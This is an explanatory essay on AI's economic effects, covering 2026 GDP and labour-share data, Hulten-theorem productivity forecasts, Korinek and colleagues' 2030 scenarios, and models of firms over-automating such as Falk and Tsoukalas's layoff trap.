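U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), which attributes an upward revision partly to investment in AI. Output rose by about 1.1 percent over those three months, so the annual rate isn't directly comparable with the yearly productivity figure. The rate also reflects the building of AI more than its use. GDP includes a new data centre when it is built, whether or not the AI inside turns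 out to be useful. Spending on imported equipment doesn't add to GDP. If a firm buys $100 of imported servers, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports.

**Labour's share.** Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The International Business Times noted in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is lower than the labour shares given earlier, partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn. Automation would push the share down, but so would stronger market power or a boom in chip makers' profits, and the share was already falling long before ChatGPT was released.

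The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The two organizations name AI as a possible cause, but their estimate depends on a trend that might have ended anyway. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do far less than it can now. Carollo and colleagues found signs that AI has affected early-career workers and some narrow occupations, which is consistent with AI causing part of the gap.

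### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures what people pay for, so it misses most of the value of free services. Suppose someone used to pay an accountant $200 to prepare a tax return and now gets equally good help from a free chatbot. If the customer spends the $200 on something else and the accountant finds other work that pays as much, GDP is unchanged, even though the customer now has both the tax return and $200 worth of other things. Gains like this appear in GDP only to the extent that people pay for AI or use it to make something they sell.

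Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality, as when a doctor charges the same but makes fewer mistakes. GDP can also overstate gains. If criminals use AI to attack computer systems, what firms spend on defence can add to GDP without making anyone better off than before the attacks. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits, so slow GDP growth would not prove that the benefits are small.

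### Hulten's theorem and a tenfold disagreement

Many forecasts of AI's effect on productivity start from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When the cost of a task falls by a small percentage, TFP rises by that percentage multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Software, for example, is about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI let developers release 30 percent more software for the same money, each release would cost 23 percent less. TFP would rise by 23 percent of 2 percent, or about 0.5 percent. Forecasters who use the theorem don't need to know how firms would rearrange their work, because firms in an efficient economy already use their resources well and a small rearrangement adds almost nothing.

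Daron Acemoglu applied this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, which is 4.6 percent of GDP. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

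Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs side by side, along with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
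|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% by 2030 | 3.1% by 2030 | 13.4% by 2030 |

(The definitions differ slightly. Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so 0.80 means that costs fall by 55 percent.)

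Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times Acemoglu's, their second is 2.2 times his, and their third is 1.5 times his. Each difference is modest for a guess about a new technology, but multiplied together they produce a tenfold gap.

Acemoglu took the 27 percent from two early experiments, including an early version of the customer-support study, and the 23 percent from research on computer vision. He thought the resulting estimate was probably too high because the experiments covered tasks with a clear measure of success. He expected AI to save less on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, where the right answer depends on context. Allowing for this lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent. According to AI Frontiers, Korinek instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI steadily becoming able to do harder tasks.

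Korinek and colleagues estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of work, 10 percent of that work is done with AI, and the saving is 30 to 45 percent. Multiplying these figures together and by labour's share gives a rough estimate that AI has already raised TFP by about 0.3 percent. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be almost invisible in the productivity statistics, which fits what Carollo and colleagues found. But it is also nearly half of Acemoglu's total for the decade. His estimate now looks too low, since AI would pass it by doing a little more than twice as much work as it did in mid-2026.

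The formula leaves out new products and faster research, and it becomes less accurate when savings are large. Korinek and colleagues therefore use it as a guide and solve a full model for their scenarios.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the scenarios in September 2026. The model follows the task approach that Zeira began and divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, about 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales or office jobs. AI affects only their tasks and does no physical work. Workers who lose cognitive jobs need time to find other ones. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues give them no probabilities.

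| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
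| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as total factor productivity (TFP) because AI makes capital more useful and firms add more of it. Electricians and carers gain because people demand more of their work as the economy grows richer, and too few office workers have retrained to do it.

In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all of the gain in GDP goes to owners of capital. The scenario easily passes the compensation test because the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose. To restore these workers' income, the government would have to give them about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States now spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent ahead on average. Korinek and colleagues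 note that no society has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

Compensating workers could be harder with a less dramatic technology. Another version uses the substantial scenario's AI but assumes that it mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks and arrives when capital is slow to grow. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, and fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Any sizeable loss in delivering the money would use up the rest.

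How workers fare depends largely on two assumptions. The first is how readily firms can add capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9 percent lower if capital responds slowly and 30 percent higher if firms can get any amount at a constant price, the case Caselli and Manning studied. The second is how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive wages can fall freely, they fall by 42 percent and few cognitive workers are unemployed. If they hardly adjust, 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

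Faster research contributes little even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. The model assumes that research spending stays the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research grows only as fast as the economy, and extra research takes decades to yield benefits. The model also leaves out most of the feedback by which AI speeds up work on better AI. Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this feedback has already begun.

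According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher.

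### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The substantial scenario's growth of 5.4 percent is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Both expect AI to become extremely capable, and Moll and Imas think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. They argue that double-digit growth would need five further conditions, all at once:

1. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
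2. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines make, which Baumol's cost disease or scarce materials could prevent.
3. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to expect this and invest. Workers who lose their jobs may spend less.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI has to automate research and cause explosive growth in technology.

These conditions are a useful list of what could go wrong, but requiring all five is too strict. In the extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15 percent even though the first and fifth conditions fail: AI does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work, and the stock of ideas grows by only 2 percent a year. Growth is fast because a large one-time gain in output arrives within a few years. It would slow once AI had spread through office work, unless robots or faster research sustained it. Moll and Imas's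 argument is stronger when applied to double-digit growth that lasts.

Their bet covers each year through 2033, so a short burst of growth would still be enough for them to lose. One calendar year at the extreme scenario's pace would raise real GDP per head by more than their limit of 15 percent. Under the substantial scenario, they would win easily.

### How forecasters have done so far

Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI overestimate growth because they see how fast their own work is changing and assume the rest of the economy will follow. But when Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too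 cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most but also guessed too low. He predicted AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September.

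These forecasts were about AI and the companies that sell it, not GDP. The two companies' revenue is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. AI can improve much faster than expected while bottlenecks keep economic growth ordinary, which is roughly what happened between 2022 and 2026. Todd's findings therefore don't refute Moll and Imas. They also give some reason to doubt forecasts of 15 percent growth or more, because some of the best-known people who make them are company leaders, the only group whose forecasts were too high.

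They cast doubt on low forecasts like Acemoglu's, which assume that AI will remain useful for only a small part of the economy's work. These forecasts multiply their inputs, so small errors in the same direction compound. If the first three inputs were each a third too low, the true TFP gain would be more than three times the estimate.

The three scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so growth figures from 2026 can't show which is closest. The share of work done with AI should give an earlier indication. That share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. To match the scenarios by 2030, it would have to double about every 28 months for the modest one, every 14 months for the substantial one and every nine or ten months for the extreme one.

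## Up to 2026: whether competing firms automate too much

Firms will decide how fast that share rises, and each will look mainly at its own costs. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers were also customers. If enough firms do the same, sales might fall so far that owners lose along with workers.

### General gluts

Economists were already arguing about this when Ricardo changed his mind about machines. The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi warned in 1819 that industry could produce more than people were able to buy, and Thomas Malthus made a similar case in 1820. They feared a "general glut", in which nearly every industry has goods it cannot sell. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say replied that people produce in order to buy, so each product creates a market for others equal to its own value. He accepted that a particular good, such as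 hats, might go unsold, but only because people had made too much of it and too little of something else.

Say's argument requires people to spend what they earn or lend it to someone who will. In a slump, many people hold on to their money or pay off debts instead. The Great Depression is the usual example of a general glut, and most economists now accept that total demand can fall short of supply for years. Automation could contribute to a shortfall if it moved income from people who spend most of it to people who don't.

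### Firms that depend on each other's wages

*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models how one firm's decisions affect demand for other firms' products. It builds on the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's idea that industrialising many sectors at once can be profitable for all of them even if no sector could break even alone.

Murphy and colleagues found that the profits of new factories alone cannot produce this result. A factory that loses money makes its owners poorer, so they buy less from everyone else. For the result to occur, the factory has to help other sectors in another way, such as by paying high wages.

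Suppose a new factory in any of ten sectors would lose 3 a year at present sales, but would pay its workers 10 more than they earn now. The workers spread this extra income evenly over the ten sectors, and each 1 of extra sales adds 0.5 to profit. If only one factory is built, it sells 1 more, which adds 0.5 to profit, so it loses 2.5. If all ten sectors build, each factory sells 10 more, which adds 5 to profit, so it makes 2.

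Firms in this example may industrialise too little, because most of the benefit of the wages they pay goes to others. But if most of the harm from wages lost to layoffs falls on other firms, each firm may automate too much.

### The layoff trap

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas developed this argument in *The AI Layoff Trap*, published in March 2026. In a simple case, two firms each pay 100 in wages, and AI would do the same work for 60. Workers spend half their pay on what the two firms sell, and they have no other income if they are laid off. A firm that automates saves 40 and cuts the firms' combined sales by 50, but the firms share sales equally, so it loses only 25.

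| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | No change | No change |
| Only the first automates | +15 | −25 |
| Both automate | −10 | −10 |

Each firm does better by automating, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

When N firms compete, each bears only 1/N of the fall in demand that its own automation causes. More competition therefore makes the excess automation worse. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it does not have this reason to automate too much.

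In the full model, a firm chooses what share α of its tasks to automate. Its profit is

Π₀ + L × (s × α − ℓ × ᾱ − (k/2) × α²)

Π₀ is profit without automation, L is the number of tasks, s is the saving on each automated task and ᾱ is the average share automated across all firms. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises faster as the firm automates more, at a rate that depends on k. The industry loses ℓ in sales for each automated task:

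ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers make up from other sources, and λ is the share of income they spend in the industry. A firm's own choice moves the average ᾱ by only 1/N as much, so its profit is highest at

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

This choice does not depend on what rivals do. If the firms chose together, they would count all the lost sales and pick (s − ℓ)/k.

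In one illustration, Falk and Tsoukalas set the wage at 1, the cost of AI at 0.30, λ at 0.5 and η at 0.3. The saving s is then 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. With four firms and k equal to the wage, each firm automates about 61 percent of its tasks, although the firms' joint profit would be highest at 35 percent. The table assumes each firm originally paid 100 in wages.

| Number of firms | Share automated | Change in each firm's profit | Income of each firm's original workers |
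|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several acting together | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Two | 53% | +4.6 | 63.3 |
| Four | 61% | +2.7 | 57.1 |
| Seven | 65% | +1.6 | 54.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

Owners and workers both do worse than if the firms had jointly limited automation. But owners still earn slightly more than before automation, unless there are very many firms. Profits fall below their original level, as in the two-firm case, only when the lost sales are large compared with the savings. So-so machines, which barely cut costs, are therefore the most likely to hurt owners as well as workers.

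### Why Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each task

*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on every automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose as a result. With four firms, the tax is three quarters of 0.35, or about 26 percent of the wage. Under the same formulas, the other policies are less effective.

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Best share for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
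| None | 61% | 35% |
| Basic income | 61% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 61% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 56% | 35% |
| Three of the four firms cooperate | 44% (the fourth: 61%) | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay | 65% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.26 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending however many people a firm lays off, so it doesn't change what the firm gains from laying off one more. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Profit-sharing helps only a little, because workers spend just half their income in the industry. Better retraining lets displaced workers keep more of their spending power, which narrows the gap even though firms then automate more.

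Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objected in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the result for basic income follows from treating it as a constant. He argues that a secure income would let people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, which would raise η. That is possible, and Falk and Tsoukalas say that their finding is not a verdict on every design. But Santens's main evidence is that Alaska's yearly dividend left total employment unchanged and slightly increased part-time work, which doesn't show that displaced workers recover more of their pay. He would also fund the payment partly by taxing automation, and that tax could change firms' decisions even if the payment did not.

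A tax on each automated task would be hard to collect. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that payroll records and purchases of AI could show how much a firm has automated. But a new firm that has never employed anyone has no record of replaced workers on which to base the tax. Firms could also automate abroad if only one country imposed the tax, so Falk and Tsoukalas discuss international coordination or charges at the border.

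They appear to have limited the role of the tax since March. According to Soranarak (2026), writing in *Paper Review* about a version dated 3 June, the tax is useful during the transition but loses its purpose once AI is so productive that even a planner who cares about workers would choose full automation. Firms and the planner then want the same thing, and the main policy becomes a basic income funded from profits. The March formulas can give a similar result. If k falls from 1 to 0.35, full automation gives the highest joint profit, so there is no excess automation for a tax to correct.

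### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, each firm always produces the same amount and sells all of it at whatever price buyers will pay. Lost demand therefore lowers prices without reducing output. In the four-firm example, each firm's revenue falls by 21.4, but buyers get the same goods for that much less. Falk and Tsoukalas call over-automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody else's gain, but they don't count this benefit to buyers.

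Counting buyers as well gives the table below. It assumes that what displaced workers earn elsewhere matches what they produce there.

| Per firm, four firms | Workers recover 30% of lost pay | Workers recover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Share automated | 61% | 69% |
| Workers | −42.9 | −6.9 |
| Owners | +2.7 | +21.1 |
| Buyers | +21.4 | +3.4 |
| Total | −18.8 | +17.6 |

Automation is still negative-sum in the first column, but mainly because displaced workers end up in much less productive work. Replacing a worker with AI costs 0.30, and the worker can then produce only 0.30 elsewhere, so society gains nothing to offset the cost of installing the AI. Even a monopolist would automate too much in this case. In the second column, most displaced workers find nearly equivalent work, and automation is clearly positive-sum despite competition between firms. The outcome therefore depends more on how well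 workers recover than on how many competitors a firm has.

In one of several extensions to the model, Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more per task than a person. Total spending in the industry does not rise with output, so a firm can gain only by taking sales from rivals, as in the contests described earlier. Suppose AI produces 10 percent more per task and each of the four firms receives 250 in sales from outside customers. Firms then automate about 80 percent of tasks instead of 61, while the share that is best for them jointly stays at 35 percent. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this measure understates the benefit of cheaper goods and does not show that better AI reduces total welfare.

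Another extension lets wages fall as firms automate. If the wage drops from 1 to 0.80, firms automate 43 percent of tasks, and the best joint share at that wage is 22 percent. The excess shrinks but doesn't disappear, and everyone still employed earns less. The extension keeps η fixed, but if lower wages led employers to rehire displaced workers, as Wicksell expected, η would rise and the excess would shrink further.

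In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the industry. If they spend half their profits there, automation falls to 56 percent, and the excess disappears only if they spend all their profits there. Spending in other industries doesn't count. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the damage because layoffs reduce sales everywhere. That is true, but profits also pay for goods and investment everywhere, and a central bank can cut interest rates when total spending falls. If something kept the industry's total sales steady, one firm's layoffs would no longer hurt its rivals, though displaced workers would still lose. The share that is best for the firms jointly would then be 70 percent, the same as they would choose separately.

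### A crash imagined for 2028

A month before *The AI Layoff Trap*, a more dramatic version of the worry upset the stock market. Citrini Research, a financial research firm, wrote *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) as a financial memo from June 2028. In it, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, American shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

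In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and use part of the savings to buy more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The displaced workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff to protect their profits. Citrini calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake". High earners do most of the spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 percent. Those workers also owe much of the country's $13 trillion in mortgages, so the trouble spreads to lenders.

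Albrecht was responding to Citrini's essay, which had appeared four days earlier, rather than to Falk and Tsoukalas. He objected to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that never circulates through the real economy. He argued that every dollar of output is income to someone, and that owners of capital either spend their income or save it, which finances investment. He also argued that Citrini had left out the stabilizing effect of prices. As AI makes services cheaper, people can afford more of them, and lower wages make it worthwhile to hire people for other work.

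Albrecht is right about Ghost GDP, but accounting identities also hold in a depression. If companies cannot sell what they make, they produce less, and income falls with output. Citrini's scenario includes such a recession in the first half of 2027.

Citrini's figures give a rough idea of how large the shortfall could be. Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income on consumption and owners spend 40 percent. Moving a tenth of GDP from workers to owners then cuts consumption by 5 percent of GDP, and other spending has to rise by the same amount to keep demand steady. In the scenario, the largest technology companies invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter in data centres, or about 2 to 3 percent of GDP a year. Some of that spending began before the layoffs, so it would fill only part of the gap. The rest would have to come from other investment, exports or government spending. A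 recession is therefore possible, but it would require both rapid layoffs and a weak response from investors and policymakers.

Lower prices may not help quickly either, because people still owe the same amount on their mortgages when their wages fall. This is the most plausible part of Citrini's scenario, and the price argument doesn't refute it.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported another reply, from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. The firm also cited an 11 percent rise over the year in job postings for software engineers, which was good evidence that the spiral had not started but weak evidence about 2028. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested a less dramatic danger, a repeat of Engels' pause, in which profits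 grow while wages stagnate. This would hurt workers without any collapse in demand. Allen said he thought a new pause had begun in the early 1970s.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models the spiral mathematically. In the model, displacement and its effect on demand work against the creation of new tasks. Depending on which is stronger, labour's share holds up, settles at a lower level or collapses. Chen derives a speed of AI progress above which it collapses, but the proof contains a sign error. Its own formula implies that faster displacement makes labour's share more stable, the opposite of the stated result. The three outcomes are a reasonable way to organise the question, but the threshold for collapse is not reliable.

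### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, found a different reason why firms might automate too fast. In their model, displaced workers take time to move to another occupation, may be unemployed or retraining for a while, and lose some of the value of their skills when they move. Their income falls and later partly recovers, but they can't borrow enough to get through the bad years. This problem can arise without a shortage of demand or a large number of competitors.

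Firms weigh income at different dates by the market interest rate, so they ignore how badly displaced workers need money early on. Suppose a little less automation would raise these workers' pay by 10 now and lower it by 12 several years later, and that the two amounts are worth the same at market interest rates. Neither a firm nor a worker with savings would see any gain in slowing down. But a worker who has run out of money might give up 15 later to have 10 now.

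Beraja and Zorzi show that taxing automation and helping people change jobs can together make displaced workers better off without making anyone worse off, so the case for the tax does not depend on caring about equality. If the government could give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition, it would not need to slow automation. In the layoff trap, by contrast, a basic income does not change firms' decisions.

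They also fitted a more detailed version to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. In this version, the best tax starts at about 5 percent of investment in automation, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, but other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, so the tax is not a Pareto improvement.

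Overall welfare rises by 0.20 percent. In an early version of the paper, released in 2022, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the gain at 4 percent. The 0.20 percent gain is small, but giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average worker, and the total would far exceed the budget of the existing American programme for workers displaced by trade.

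The case for slowing automation is stronger here than in the layoff trap, because people who lose their jobs often do struggle to borrow. But the estimate comes from decades of fairly gradual automation. If AI displaced many office workers within a few years, more people could be short of money at once, and a tax designed for a 25-year transition could come too late.

### What the data would have to show

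Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits at the same time as mass layoffs. They expect the problem to be worst in industries with many competing firms and very capable AI. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies.

Falling profits would not prove their case, because AI also makes it easier for new firms to enter an industry, and ordinary competition passes savings on to customers. The test could also miss real cases, since profits in their four-firm example are slightly higher than before automation. A better test would compare firms that have automated equally but sell to different customers. If the demand effect is real, restaurants and shops in places with many layoffs should lose more sales than similar businesses elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots found a local effect of this kind. But spending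 could have risen in other places, so researchers would also need to check whether national spending fell.

The share of lost pay that workers recover is probably the most useful number to track, because it largely determines whether the layoff trap is a serious problem. Measuring it requires following the same people for years after they lose their jobs. Their bank and credit records could also test Beraja and Zorzi's argument. If displaced workers cut their spending sharply, run out of savings and cannot get loans even though their pay later recovers, slowing automation or giving them cash early would help.

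Layoff figures might not show the start of the problem. Chen expects firms to stop hiring before they dismiss many people, so the change would show up in job postings and not in unemployment claims. The shortfall in American white-collar hiring fits this pattern, but the economy was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, so a general shortage of demand had not appeared. Because people who were never hired have no lost job to record, researchers would have to compare their earnings with those of similar people who entered the workforce a few years earlier.
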